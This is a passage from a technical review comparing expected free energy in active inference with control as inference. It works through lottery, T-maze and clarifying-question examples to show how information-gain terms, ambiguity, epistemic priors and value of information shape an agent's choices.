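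In this form, the lottery's bonus of 0.69 is the information gain, because the agent learns how the coin lands by taking the risk. The agent plays only once, so it can't use this information. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* notes more generally that when an agent can observe the whole state, salience equals the entropy of the predicted states rather than dropping to zero. The study therefore omits the salience term and keeps only novelty.

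Novelty shrinks as the agent learns, as one would hope. Suppose the agent doesn't know the lottery's odds and initially considers every probability of winning equally likely. One play then has an expected novelty of 0.19, so G for the risky action falls to 4.43 and the agent takes it 4.3% of the time. After ten wins and ten losses, the novelty of another play is 0.02. The bonus for seeing how the coin lands is still 0.69, and it stays there however often the agent plays.

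### Finding the cue in a maze

Van Oostrum and colleagues work through a standard example in which information is useful. An agent starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze and has two moves. A reward lies in the left or the right arm, with equal probability, and a cue at a fourth location shows which. An agent that enters an arm has to stay there. If it chose correctly, it finds the reward 98% of the time, and if it chose wrongly, it finds a loss 98% of the time. The preference prior gives weights of 3 to finding the reward, 2 to finding nothing, and 1 to a loss.

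The agent finds nothing at the cue, but the visit has an information gain of 0.69. Guessing an arm has a worse expected log preference than finding nothing (0.55 against 0.69 before normalising) and an information gain of 0.60, because the result also tells the agent where the reward was. After adding up the steps and applying the softmax over all sixteen plans, the agent's first move is to the cue 32% of the time and to each arm 26% of the time, and it stays at the centre 16% of the time. Without the information term, the cue would score the same as the centre. Once the agent has seen the cue, it has nothing more to learn, and the arm that the cue pointed to has the lowest G.

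Oddly, however, the best-scoring plan at the start is to go to the cue and stay there. Its score counts the information gain twice, because the agent scores the second step using its present uncertainty about the reward, as if the first visit had taught it nothing. Van Oostrum and colleagues present the step-by-step sum as an approximation to a formula that scores the whole sequence at once, and in that formula a second visit to the cue adds no information. The approximation does little harm here because the agent re-plans after each move, but it could matter more for an agent that commits to long plans.

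Plans also get credit for answers that they can't use. In "ask, then send to Lee", the question lowers reward by 0.5 and adds 0.61 in information, so summed over its steps this plan beats "wait, then send to Lee". The agent will use the answer when it re-plans, so the information term makes up for a weakness in scoring plans instead of policies. But the term always counts one natural-log unit of information as one unit of reward, however useful the answer is.

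### What the algebra assumes

The two forms are equal only if the agent updates its beliefs by exact Bayesian inference. *Active Digital Twins via Active Inference* (2025), which adapts the score to software models that track a physical object, includes a third term in G, the expected divergence of the approximate belief from the exact one. This term is never negative, and most papers drop it by assuming that inference is exact.

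Dropping it makes an agent that overreacts to evidence overestimate its information gain. If the assistant treats the reply that is right 90% of the time as certain, its beliefs move further than they should, and it computes an information gain of 0.64 for the question, twice the true figure of 0.32.

Papers also differ in whether they assume that an agent prefers certain observations or certain states. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues investigated whether one definition can produce all the formulas in use. They separate a forecast distribution, which describes what the agent predicts, from a target distribution, which describes what it wants. They do this because Bayes' rule applies only within a single distribution, and many published derivations apply it across two.

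They count four formulas: risk over observations plus ambiguity, expected log preference plus information gain, risk over states plus ambiguity, and a fourth that combines the entropy of the predicted states with the expected log probability of the whole future under the target. If the forecast and the target share the same p(y | x), then

risk over observations + ambiguity = preference and information form ≤ risk over states + ambiguity = entropy and energy form

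The gap in the middle is the average divergence of the forecast's distribution over states given an observation from the target's. It is zero when the observation always identifies the state.

| Definition chosen | Formulas it recovers | Derivation from first principles |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over observations + ambiguity | All four, two of them only as upper bounds | None |
| Risk over states + ambiguity | The two on the right of the inequality | Yes, in a 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston |

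So the version that recovers everything has no derivation, unlike the version that recovers half. Champion and colleagues say that an agent that minimises the upper bound will also minimise the smaller score. That is too strong, since the plan with the lowest upper bound need not have the lowest score.

They leave open whether scoring plans on states or on observations changes behaviour, but a small example indicates that it can. Suppose there are two states and two observations. Each state produces its own observation 60% of the time and the other one 40% of the time. The agent prefers the first state with 90% probability, which implies preferring the first observation with 58%. One plan leads to the first state for certain and another leads to the second. Scored on states, the plans differ by 2.20 and the agent picks the first plan 90% of the time. The difference falls to 0.06 when they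 are scored on observations, and the agent picks the first plan only 52% of the time, because the observations are so noisy that both states look almost equally good.

The same noise restricts which preferences make sense. Champion and colleagues use these 60/40 odds to show that an agent can't consistently want the first observation 80% of the time. No mixture of the two states produces it more than 60% of the time, and solving for the matching preferences over states gives "probabilities" of 2 and −1. The conflict arises only if a model uses preferences over both observations and states, so a programmer can avoid it by picking one. They consider preferences over states safer in principle, but point out that when a system learns its own states with neural networks, nobody may know which internal state to prefer.

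Some older papers also assumed that the target shares the forecast's p(x | y), in addition to its p(y | x). Champion and colleagues prove that the agent's preferences over states must then equal its ordinary prior over states, so it could want only what it already expected. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge and colleagues call the versions over states and over observations mathematically equivalent, but their algebra needs both assumptions.

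### Is it free energy in the future?

The usual argument for G starts from the free energy principle. If agents act to minimise free energy, an agent should believe that it will pick plans that minimise its future free energy. G is supposed to be that future free energy, averaged over the observations the agent predicts.

Millidge and colleagues accept the argument up to its last step. They say any "free energy in the future" should measure the divergence between the agent's belief after an observation and its generative model, so that minimising it improves the belief. It should also be an upper bound on the expected surprise, −E[log p̂(y)], because agents following the free energy principle keep surprise low. They build the quantity in three steps.

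1. Take the variational free energy of the present, E[log q(x | y) − log p(y, x)].
2. Replace the generative model with p̃(y, x), a copy in which the agent's preferences have taken the place of its ordinary expectations.
3. Average over the observations that the plan is predicted to produce.

They call the result the free energy of the future, and the difference from G is a single term:

free energy of the future = E[ log q(x | y) − log p̃(y, x) ]

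G = E[ log q(x | u) − log p̃(y, x) ]

G differs from the free energy of the future in using the belief before the observation, q(x | u), instead of the belief after it, q(x | y). Subtracting G from the free energy of the future leaves E[log( q(x | y) / q(x | u) )], the information gain, so G equals the free energy of the future minus the information gain. On this account, the information term is in G because of how G was defined, not because it follows from minimising free energy.

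The free energy of the future can either ignore information or penalise it, depending on how the preferences enter p̃. If p̃ is the preferred distribution of observations times the agent's own p(x | y), then with exact inference only the expected log preference remains. In the lottery this gives scores of 1.31 and 5.31, and the agent takes the risk 1.8% of the time. If p̃ instead combines the agent's forecast of the states with the same preferred distribution of observations in every state, the information gain is added to the score, so the agent is penalised for learning anything. Millidge and colleagues emphasise this second case and conclude that such an agent tries to explore as little as possible. The penalty is the same as the complexity term in ordinary variational inference, which keeps a belief close to the prior unless the data support a change.

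G also fails as an upper bound on expected surprise. With exact inference, G is lower than the expected surprise by the amount of the information gain, and lowering G can widen this gap. With poor inference, the approximation error can push G above the expected surprise, but agents reduce this error as they learn. Millidge and colleagues found that the obvious ways to repair the derivation need an assumption that prevents the agent from learning from observations. One repair assumes that observations are independent of states, and another that beliefs after an observation equal beliefs before it.

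### An alternative with a cleaner origin

Their own proposal starts from a different goal. An agent should act so that what it predicts matches what it wants, over states and observations together:

free energy of the expected future = D( q(y, x | u) ‖ p̃(y, x) )

This splits into the average divergence of p(y | x) from the preferred observations, minus the information gain. The information gain is the same as in G, and here it follows from the definition of a divergence. Unlike G, this quantity becomes ordinary variational free energy once the agent has made its observation, so the same formula covers both perception and planning.

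The free energy of the expected future equals G minus the ambiguity. With exact inference and preferences over observations, it equals the risk. Millidge and colleagues describe removing the ambiguity term as giving the agent an additional drive to explore, since it no longer avoids states whose observations are hard to predict. They suggest using this free energy as a direct replacement for G.

The replacement causes a problem when the assistant chooses whom to ask. Suppose it can ask one of three people the question about Sam: one who always answers correctly, one who is right 90% of the time, and one who answers at random. The assistant has no preference between hearing "Lee" and hearing "Ortiz", so p̂ is 50/50. The lowest score in each column is the best.

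| Reply | Information gain | Free energy of the future | G | Free energy of the expected future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Random | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

G favours asking the person who knows. The free energy of the future scores both people equally, though the version with the penalty would favour the random reply, at 0.69 against 1.30 for the correct one. The free energy of the expected future favours the person who answers at random, because random answers match the 50/50 preference exactly. It has a better derivation than G but makes the worse choice in this case. The ambiguity term weakens G's derivation, but it also keeps G from scoring noise as information.

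Millidge and colleagues object to the claim that the free energy principle requires G, but not to using G. They accept the practical case for it, that exploring has a short-term disadvantage but a later benefit, and that the information gain shrinks towards zero as the agent learns.

### Replies and further challenges

One reply is that G, according to *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, supports behaviour that is optimal under both Bayesian decision theory, which maximises expected utility, and optimal experimental design, which chooses the most informative test. This is right in two special cases. If no plan offers any information, minimising G maximises expected log preference, and if the agent has no preferences among outcomes, minimising G maximises information gain. But it doesn't follow that the sum is optimal when both terms matter, because neither theory specifies how much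 reward a unit of information is worth. G fixes that value at one, which is wrong in the lottery, where the agent gives up reward for a fact that it can't use. Bayes-optimal planning values information only for the reward it brings.

The same paper also claims that "one cannot learn to be curious", which seems to me better founded. It argues that information gain depends on what the agent currently believes, so no fixed rule from observations to actions can capture it. An observation that was informative yesterday may not be today.

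For the derivation, *Active inference and artificial reasoning* refers to a version of the free energy principle that works with whole paths through time. Champion and colleagues examined this route as presented in two 2023 papers by Friston and co-workers. It makes the four formulas equal, but only when the system has almost no random fluctuations and senses its environment almost perfectly, so that ambiguity is zero. Friston and co-workers keep the ambiguity term in applications so that the agent seeks out unambiguous situations, although the proof covers only the case where that term is zero.

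A more constructive reply is to keep the ordinary variational free energy and change the model. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) and *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) add factors to the model, called epistemic priors, so that minimising this free energy recovers G plus a complexity term.

Gershman points out how much G depends on the preference prior. If we read the probability of observations in the formula as the agent's own prediction, with no separate preferences, the risk is zero and G reduces to the ambiguity. Gershman describes such an agent as preferring informative and predictable observations. It matches a pure information-seeker only if inference is exact and the plan fully determines the observations. This agent has no reason to prefer either action in the lottery, since both have zero ambiguity. Any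 interest in reward therefore comes from the preference distribution that the designer adds.

The most radical challenge is that active inference doesn't need G at all. Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, considers an agent that models the world as a hidden Markov model. The usual derivation of G, Kenny finds, relies on two approximations:

- q(x | y) ≈ q(x), meaning that future observations won't change the agent's beliefs;
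- p(x, y) ≈ q(x | y) p(y), meaning that the agent's approximate belief can stand in for the model's exact one.

Taken together, they make states and observations independent, so the information gain that G is famous for would have to be zero. Without the approximations, the expected value of future free energy is

D( q(x) ‖ p(x) ) + H( q(y) )

This is again the free energy of the future, which Kenny derives from a different starting point. The entropy of the observations now counts against a plan.

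Kenny proposes dropping the entropy and minimising one divergence, D(q(x, y) ‖ p(x, y)), over the past and the future together. For the past, this is the ordinary variational free energy of what the agent has already seen, and for the future it is the divergence of the predicted states from the model's. Standard variational inference algorithms lower a quantity of this form with every update. Kenny points out that they are not guaranteed to do the same for G, because G is not a divergence. The agent chooses between plans by comparing its predicted states with its preferred ones. This comparison is the risk over states in Champion and colleagues' scheme, but Kenny's method leaves out the ambiguity.

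This doesn't change the lottery scores, which are again 1.31 and 4.62, because the agent sees the state. The difference appears when something is hidden. Kenny expects that minimising the divergence will tend to increase the information gain, but acknowledges that it need not. It doesn't in the example of the two Sams, because asking the user has no effect on which Sam the user meant. The predicted states are the same whether or not the assistant asks, and whether the reply is reliable or random. The divergence therefore doesn't include the value of the answer, while the 0.5 penalty for asking still counts against the question.

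## Converting one objective into the other

Several authors have converted control as inference into active inference, or the reverse, to find out where the information term in G comes from. The conversion works, but it always requires changing something else, such as where the model encodes the agent's preferences or what counts as a prior.

For every objective in this section, lower is better, and the agent draws a plan u with probability proportional to p(u) exp(−objective).

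### Value as a likelihood or as a prior

*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) applies both theories to the same partially observed problem. Its printed equations switch sign between lines and make the logarithm of the preference prior, instead of the prior itself, proportional to exp(R). This report corrects both errors.

For control as inference, the cost is the divergence of the agent's belief about states and actions from a model that also contains an observation and a "yes" for optimality. It has four terms:

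cost = −E[R] + D( q(x) ‖ predicted x ) + E[ D( q(u | x) ‖ p(u | x) ) ] − E[ log p(y | x) ]

Levine's correction sets the state divergence to zero by making the agent believe its own model's predictions. With a uniform prior over actions, the action divergence is the usual entropy bonus. The last term, which Millidge and colleagues call observation ambiguity, penalises states that produce noisy observations.

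For active inference, the cost is G, here in its preference and information form:

G(u) = −E[ log p̂(y) ] − information gain

Some differences between the theories turn out to be superficial. Control as inference usually finds policies and active inference usually scores plans, but Millidge and colleagues derive both versions of both. Rewards can depend on states and actions or on observations, and it is easy to translate between the two. What remains is the place where value enters the model. Control as inference puts it in a likelihood, the probability of "yes" given the state, and active inference puts it in a prior over observations. Bayes' rule connects a likelihood to a prior:

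p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y) / p(x)

(The paper prints the fraction upside down.) Taking logarithms and averaging gives

−E[ log p(y | x) ] = −E[ log p(y) ] − information gain

So a cost written with a likelihood equals a cost written with a prior, minus an information gain. We can use this to ask what reward would make a control-as-inference agent with fixed dynamics behave like an active inference agent. The answer is

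R̃(x, y) = log p̂(y) + log( p(y | x) / q(y | u) )

The second part is a bonus for observations that the true state makes more probable than the agent expected. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that the user means Lee and asks a user who always answers correctly. The reply "Lee" earns a bonus of 0.36 and the reply "Ortiz" earns 1.20, for an average of 0.61, which is the information gain given earlier. If the assistant had been 98% sure of Lee, the reply "Lee" would have earned 0.02. The reward therefore depends on what the agent believes as well as on what happens.

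Millidge and colleagues tested the effect of moving the preferences into the likelihood, p̃(y | x), by building a hybrid they call "likelihood-AIF". It is active inference with that one change, so the prior over states stays accurate. The resulting objective has no information gain term.

| Term in the cost | Control as inference, partially observed | Likelihood-AIF | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
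| Value | −E[R] | −E[log p̃(y given x)] | −E[log p̂(y)] |
| State divergence | Yes, zero with fixed dynamics | Yes, zero with fixed dynamics | No |
| Action divergence, for policies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Observation ambiguity | Yes | No | No |
| Information gain | No | No | Yes, as a bonus |

If log p̃(y | x) equals the reward, the hybrid has exactly the same objective as control as inference on a fully observed problem, even when the hybrid agent can't observe the state. The observation then replaces the optimality variable, so nothing in the model describes what the agent will really see. Control as inference has both variables, so it can model the sensors separately from the goals.

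The "No" for ambiguity in the last column depends on how one writes G, since writing it as risk plus ambiguity gives the same number. G penalises noisy observations but also rewards the agent for observations it can't yet predict. An agent with only the ambiguity penalty would be indifferent between waiting in silence and asking a user who always answers correctly, because neither involves noise. If the agent has equal preferences over what it hears, G favours asking by 0.61.

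Under control as inference, an agent can explore with a purpose if its policy can use the answer to a question it asks. The reward-maximising assistant in the first section also asked, because the question reduced reward by only 0.5. For such agents, Millidge and colleagues go too far in concluding that active inference explores with a purpose while control as inference explores only at random, through its entropy bonus.

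They also draw a philosophical contrast between control as inference, in which the agent has an accurate model of the world and separate goals, and active inference, in which the agent's model is biased to predict that its preferences will come true. But the bias is only in the distribution the agent compares its forecast with, and the forecast itself still has to be accurate. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) keeps the formal part of the contrast and treats it as a choice between two ways of implementing one duality.

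### Pretending to have observed the goal

Imohiosen, Watson and Peters (2020), in *Active Inference or Control as Inference?*, reached a seemingly different conclusion. They found that active inference is control as inference on a partially observed problem if the cost is a function of the observations.

Imohiosen and colleagues replace the optimality variable with a pretend measurement. Suppose a heating controller has a cost of 2d², where d is the number of degrees between the room and the target. The exponential of −2d² has the shape of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half a degree. Conditioning on success is then the same as pretending that a thermometer with a typical error of half a degree has already read the target temperature. A higher cost for the same deviation corresponds to a more accurate thermometer. They regard the optimality variable as a generalisation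 of this idea to costs that aren't quadratic.

The controller can now use one sequence of measurements, with real readings up to the present and desired readings afterwards. By minimising a single free energy over the whole sequence, it estimates the state from the past and chooses actions for the future. The noise in the observation model describes the real sensor up to the present and encodes the cost afterwards.

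This works only if the desired quantity is the same function of states and actions that the sensor measures. A robot arm might have sensors in its joints but a goal for where its hand should be. Control as inference can handle this by computing the hand's position from the joint angles. But the sensor readings and the goal then describe different quantities, so the match with active inference fails unless the designer restates the goal in terms of joint angles or has the sensors measure the hand's position.

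The result also depends on what "active inference" means. Imohiosen and colleagues use a free energy of the future in which the desired observation is a fixed piece of data. The agent doesn't average over observations it might receive, so the objective has no information gain term. Millidge and colleagues compare control as inference with G, which does average over possible observations, so the two papers are compatible. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* states that control as inference is active inference with the free energy of the future as its objective, and that active inference is control as inference with G as a nonstandard objective.

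The term "control as inference" is still sometimes used in the broader sense. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes active inference as "a form of control-as-inference" and encodes goals by multiplying the model by a distribution over preferred future observations. That description doesn't specify whether the agent's objective includes an information term.

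### Information as extra factors in the model

Nuijten and colleagues wanted to keep the information term while minimising an ordinary variational free energy. They start from the generative model multiplied by a preference prior over states, p̂(x). The free energy of this product contains the expected log preference but lacks three parts of G: the entropy term of the risk, the ambiguity and the novelty. For each missing part, they add to the model a factor called an epistemic prior, whose average negative logarithm equals that part.

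| Epistemic prior | Proportional to | What it adds to the free energy |
|---|---|---|
| p̃(u) | exp( entropy of q(x given u) ) | Minus the entropy of the predicted states |
| p̃(x) | exp( −average entropy of q(y given x, θ) ) | Ambiguity |
| p̃(y, x) | exp( divergence of q(θ given y, x) from q(θ given x) ) | Minus novelty |

The free energy of the enlarged model is then

F[q] = E[ G(u) ] + D( q ‖ p ) + constant

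Minimising it over plans gives q(u) ∝ p(u) exp(−G(u) − C(u)), where the complexity C(u) measures how far the agent's beliefs under plan u depart from the original model. If the beliefs follow the model exactly, C is zero and q(u) is again the softmax over G.

In the lottery, the safe action has one possible outcome and the risky action has two equally probable ones, so p̃ gives them weights of 1 and 2. These weights double the odds of taking the risk, as G did in the previous section. Nuijten and colleagues interpret p̃(u) as a preference for keeping future options open, but that doesn't fit the lottery, where the agent can't control how the coin lands. They acknowledge that they chose the priors by working backwards from the decomposition they wanted, not for their intuitive appeal.

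The definition of ambiguity has also changed. In a 2025 version of the paper, Nuijten and colleagues measured it with the parameters unknown, as the entropy of q(y | x). Novelty then exactly cancels the part of the ambiguity that comes from not knowing the parameters, and only irreducible noise remains. For example, a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely, has the same average irreducible noise (0.50) as a coin known to land heads 20% of the time. The 2025 formula therefore gives both coins a score of 0.50, and the agent has no reason to study the unfamiliar one. The published formula measures ambiguity with the parameters known, and gives the unfamiliar coin 0.31 and the familiar one 0.50. The lower score gives the agent a reason to learn the unfamiliar coin's bias.

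### Two corrections, and a condition

Adding epistemic priors does not remove the optimism bias, and the complexity term does little to correct it. If the agent can choose its belief about the coin, it minimises the sum of G and the complexity. G pulls the belief towards the preference prior, and the complexity pulls it towards the true probabilities. The resulting belief is proportional to the square root of the product of the two distributions, which in the lottery puts the chance of the good result at 99.3%. The agent then takes the risk 58% of the time, about as often as under plain conditioning.

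Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues addressed this by separating two corrections. They first proved that epistemic priors are equivalent to adding entropies to the free energy of the preference-weighted model. At each step, with x before the action and x′ after it, the addition is

2H(y | x′, θ) − H(x′ | x, u) − H(y | x′)

The prior on actions contributes −H(x′ | x, u). The term H(y | x′, θ) appears twice. One copy is the ambiguity, and the other, minus H(y | x′), is the negative of the novelty. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* confirms that the factor of two is correct, because the ambiguity and novelty priors each contribute one copy.

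They then proved that planning over policies also needs the planning correction H(u | x). They argue that the information correction changes which outcomes the agent values, while the planning correction makes the agent commit to a policy. The table lists their objectives and one we added, which has only the information correction. We also calculated how often each agent takes the lottery's risk.

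| Objective | Added at each step | Risk taken, beliefs about the coin free | Risk taken, true odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal inference | Nothing | 58% | 1.8% |
| Marginal inference with epistemic priors | 2H(y given x′, θ) − H(x′ given x, u) − H(y given x′) | 58% | 3.5% |
| Cross-entropy planning | H(u given x) | Always | Never |
| Risk-minimising planning | H(u given x) − H(x′ given x, u) | Always | Never |
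| Planning with expected free energy | H(u given x) + 2H(y given x′, θ) − H(x′ given x, u) − H(y given x′) | Always | Never |

Even the complete objective in the last row has the same weakness as the planning correction alone. An agent that is free to believe it will be lucky always takes the risk. The theorem allows any belief q, so proper planning with expected free energy also requires the agent's beliefs about the dynamics to match the true dynamics.

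This condition matters less when the environment is nearly deterministic. If no action has a random result, H(x′ | x, u) is zero and risk-minimising planning is the same as cross-entropy planning. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues also point out that specifying a planner involves three separate choices: the generative model, which variables the agent controls or observes, and the entropy correction. Only the entropy correction is distinctive to active inference, so active inference and control as inference can use the same model of the world.

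### Information as a constraint

*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (Kouw, 2026) gets the same plans without adding anything to the model. The derivation has three steps.

1. Include the predicted observations in the belief, so that the objective is a proper free energy, and fix every belief except the one about plans to match the model.
2. Require the average information gain about states and parameters to be at least the entropy of the preference prior.
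3. Minimise the free energy under this requirement, using a multiplier γ for the constraint.

After the first step, the cost is only

D( q(u) ‖ p(u) ) − E[ log p̂(y) ]

which is Levine's corrected control as inference for plans, with log p̂(y) as the reward. The constraint adds the information term:

q(u) ∝ p(u) exp( E[ log p̂(y) ] + γ × information gain )

Setting γ = 0 gives control as inference, and setting γ = 1 gives exactly the softmax over G. This is the clearest of the conversions because it reduces the difference between the two theories to one number, the amount of reward the agent would give up for a unit of information. In the lottery, the agent takes the risk 1.8% of the time at γ = 0, 3.5% at γ = 1 and 6.8% at γ = 2.

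In Kouw's method, the constraint determines γ. If the agent's plans already supply enough information, γ is zero. If they don't but some mixture of plans could, exactly one value of γ satisfies the constraint. If even the most informative plan falls short, no value works, and Kouw's program stops at a cap of 1,000, where the agent in effect picks the most informative plan.

The constraint doesn't favour γ = 1 over other values. The lottery's preference prior has an entropy of 0.58, and only the risky action gives information, 0.69 each time. To gain the required 0.58 on average, the agent must take the risk 84% of the time, which needs a γ of about 8.2. Since Kouw's agent carries out its most probable action, it would take the losing gamble every time. The entropy of the preferences is also a strange measure of how much an agent ought to learn. If an agent doesn't care which outcome it gets,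 its preferences have the highest entropy, so it must gather the most information. Kouw describes γ as solved instead of tuned, but choosing the minimum amount of information has the same effect as choosing γ.

### What happens to the ambiguity term

Kouw's first step also corrects the 2020 comparison. Once the belief includes the predicted observations, their contribution to the free energy is

E[ log q(y | x) ] − E[ log p(y | x) ]

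The agent predicts observations with its own model, so q(y | x) = p(y | x), the difference is zero, and the ambiguity term disappears. Kouw calls the remainder the risk, but the formula in the proof contains only the expected log preference, without the entropy of the predicted observations.

The control-as-inference objective that Millidge and colleagues minimize keeps the term −E[log p(y | x)] because the observation y appears in the model but not in the belief. Leaving y out of the belief is correct for observations the agent has already made, since they are fixed data and log p(y | x) measures how well a state explains them. But a future observation isn't data yet. One can sum over its possible values, in which case the probabilities add up to one and contribute nothing, or include it in the belief, in which case the term cancels. The 2020 formula instead averages over future observations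 as if each had already happened.

Kouw's argument is about G, which has the same mismatch and gets its ambiguity term in the same way. But the algebra applies equally to control as inference, so the claim that it keeps an ambiguity term on partially observed problems doesn't hold for planning. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* traces the ambiguity term to how each theory encodes its goals. The cancellation is a simpler explanation, and it removes a row from the first table in this section. With the dynamics fixed, the two theories' scores for plans then differ only in the information gain.

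The ambiguity term affects how a control-as-inference agent that scores fixed plans chooses between the previous section's three options: asking someone who is always right, usually right or right only by chance. With the term, the options score 0, 0.33 and 0.69, where lower is better. Without it, they all score the same, because a fixed plan can't use the answer.

### Where the objectives coincide

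In the table below, "control as inference" means the version with fixed dynamics that scores plans, and its reward is the logarithm of the preference prior.

| Condition | What coincides |
|---|---|
| Nothing is random or hidden | Plain conditioning, control as inference and active inference |
| Every plan offers the same information gain | Control as inference and active inference |
| The temperature approaches zero | The best plan under both theories, unless two plans tie on expected reward |
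| Preferences move from the prior into the likelihood | Active inference and control as inference on a fully observed problem (Millidge and colleagues) |
| The free energy of the future replaces G, and the cost is a function of the observations | Active inference and partially observed control as inference (Imohiosen and colleagues) |
| The agent sees the whole state | Active inference and KL control, the penalised-dynamics problem that Todorov and Kappen studied (Millidge and colleagues) |
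| The information multiplier equals 1 | Constrained control as inference and active inference (Kouw) |
| The risk term is absent | Active inference and Bayesian experimental design (Nuijten and colleagues) |

The second row is the most useful in practice. If all plans are equally informative, the information term is constant and does not affect the choice, however random the outcomes are and however else the plans differ. An experiment can therefore distinguish the two theories only if its options differ in how informative they are.

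### Are belief-dependent priors still priors?

A prior in Bayesian inference is fixed before the inference begins, but the formulas for the epistemic priors contain q, the belief that the inference is supposed to produce. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the problem as a search for a fixed point, a belief q that minimises the free energy when the priors are computed from q itself. They argue that the dependence is unavoidable because the value of information is defined by how observations would change beliefs. In their tests, standard optimisation converged reliably.

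That is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't make the factors priors, as the lottery shows. In the solution where the agent believes the true odds, the factors are 2 for the risky action and 1 for the safe one. If we freeze them and condition in the ordinary way, as we could with any real prior, the risky action has a weight of 2 × 0.50 and the safe action 0.37, so the agent takes the risk 73% of the time instead of 3.5%. It also believes that the coin will almost certainly land well, which leaves it almost nothing to learn. Recomputing the factors from this belief brings the 2 down to nearly 1, and the probability of taking the risk settles at 58%. The result depends on whether we hold the dynamics fixed and on how we solve the circular problem.

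The normalising constant for p̃(u) raises the same difficulty because it is the logarithm of a sum of exponentiated entropies, which depend on q. In the lottery, it is 1.10 if the agent believes the true odds and 0.71 under the earlier optimistic belief. Nuijten and colleagues say that normalising the priors shifts the free energy by a constant and so can't move its minimum, but the shift is constant only if the agent's beliefs about the dynamics are fixed.

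The factors also depend on the method of approximation. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* notes that a common simplification treats beliefs about parameters as independent of states and observations, which makes q(θ | y, x) equal to q(θ). The novelty prior is then flat, so the agent no longer favors plans that would teach it about the parameters. The paper restores the term by giving each step of the plan its own copy of the parameter belief. An ordinary prior would not disappear under a cruder approximation to the posterior.

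Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues partly concede the point by replacing the priors with explicit entropy corrections and optimising everything jointly. A conditional entropy is the smallest value of E[−log r(y | x)] over all distributions r, so each entropy adds a distribution to optimise. The objective is minimised over that distribution if the entropy has a plus sign and maximised if it has a minus sign. The combined problem has no general guarantee of convergence, unlike the minimisation of an ordinary free energy on a tree-shaped model. In their grid worlds, an older method that alternates between updating beliefs and literal priors missed actions whose only value was novelty. But that method also left out the novelty prior, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the failure came from treating the factors as priors.

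It seems more accurate to call the epistemic priors part of the objective. Kouw similarly argues that desired outcomes "should not be viewed as a priori knowledge". The label matters little to an engineer, because the factors let existing inference software plan with G. It matters more for the free energy principle, which holds that planning is the same inference as perception, because perception doesn't require a model that changes with its own conclusions.

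The conversion also works in the opposite direction. R̃ turned an active inference agent into a control-as-inference agent by letting the reward depend on belief. If we can choose such a reward after observing a system, we can describe its choices with either theory. To test which objective a system follows, we have to fix the reward on independent grounds before measuring how much of it the system gives up for information.

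## Whether an agent needs an information bonus in order to seek information

An agent that cares only about reward will still give up some reward for information if the information lets it gain at least as much reward later. An agent that minimizes expected free energy also values information for its own sake. To find out how much difference this makes, we can fix the rewards in advance and calculate the most reward each kind of agent would give up to ask a question.

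### Ask or guess

A user wants either A or B, and the assistant thinks each is equally likely. A right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores −4. The assistant can first ask which one the user wants, which lowers the score by c, and the user always replies clearly.

A reward maximiser that plans over policies expects a reward of −2 if it guesses and −c if it asks and then gives the user what they named, so it asks whenever c is below 2.

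A reward maximiser that compares fixed plans never asks. "Ask, then answer A" scores −c − 2, because the plan answers A even when the user says B, which happens half the time. Answering A at once scores −2, so asking scores lower however small the penalty c for asking is. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) points out that standard expected free energy has the same limitation because it also scores fixed plans.

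The information gain partly makes up for this. The reply settles a fifty-fifty question, so the gain is ln 2, or about 0.69, and "ask, then answer A" has a better G than "answer A" whenever c is below 0.69. Once the reply arrives, the agent re-plans and gives the right answer. This calculation counts only the information gained from the question. If the user's reaction also revealed whether an answer was right, guessing would be as informative as asking, and an agent that scored the whole sequence at once would never ask.

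Now suppose a wrong answer costs only 0.5.

| Agent | Asks if c is below (wrong answer costs 4) | Asks if c is below (wrong answer costs 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser, policies | 2 | 0.25 |
| Reward maximiser, fixed plans | Never asks | Never asks |
| Expected free energy, fixed plans | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The reward maximiser's limit on the penalty it will accept for asking falls as the penalty for a wrong answer falls, but the limit under expected free energy stays the same. The agent with the bonus can therefore ask too rarely or too often. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 4 and asking a penalty of 1, it guesses and averages −2, when asking would have given −1. If both penalties are 0.5, it asks and gets −0.5, when guessing would have averaged −0.25. The two limits are equal only when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 1.39.

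The bonus can also be too small or too large at the same stake, depending on the assistant's confidence. With the penalty for a wrong answer still at 4, asking is worth 0.4 in reward and 0.32 in information when the assistant is 90% confident that the user wants A. At 99% confidence, asking is worth 0.04 in reward and 0.06 in information. So the agent with the bonus asks too little below about 95% confidence and too much above it.

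### The value of information

The reward maximiser's limit has a name in decision theory. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, takes the definition from Ronald Howard's work of 1966 and its extension to imperfect observations:

value of information = E over y [ max over u of E[ R | y, u ] ] − max over u of E[ R | u ]

The first term is the reward the agent expects if it can see y before it acts (0 in the example), and the second is the reward it expects if it must act now (−2). The difference is never negative, since an agent that plans well can always ignore what it has seen. It is zero when no possible observation would change the action.

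The value of information and the information gain respond differently to the quality of an answer. If the user names the wrong option 10% of the time, the value of information falls by a fifth, from 2 to 1.6, while the information gain falls by almost half, from 0.69 to 0.37.

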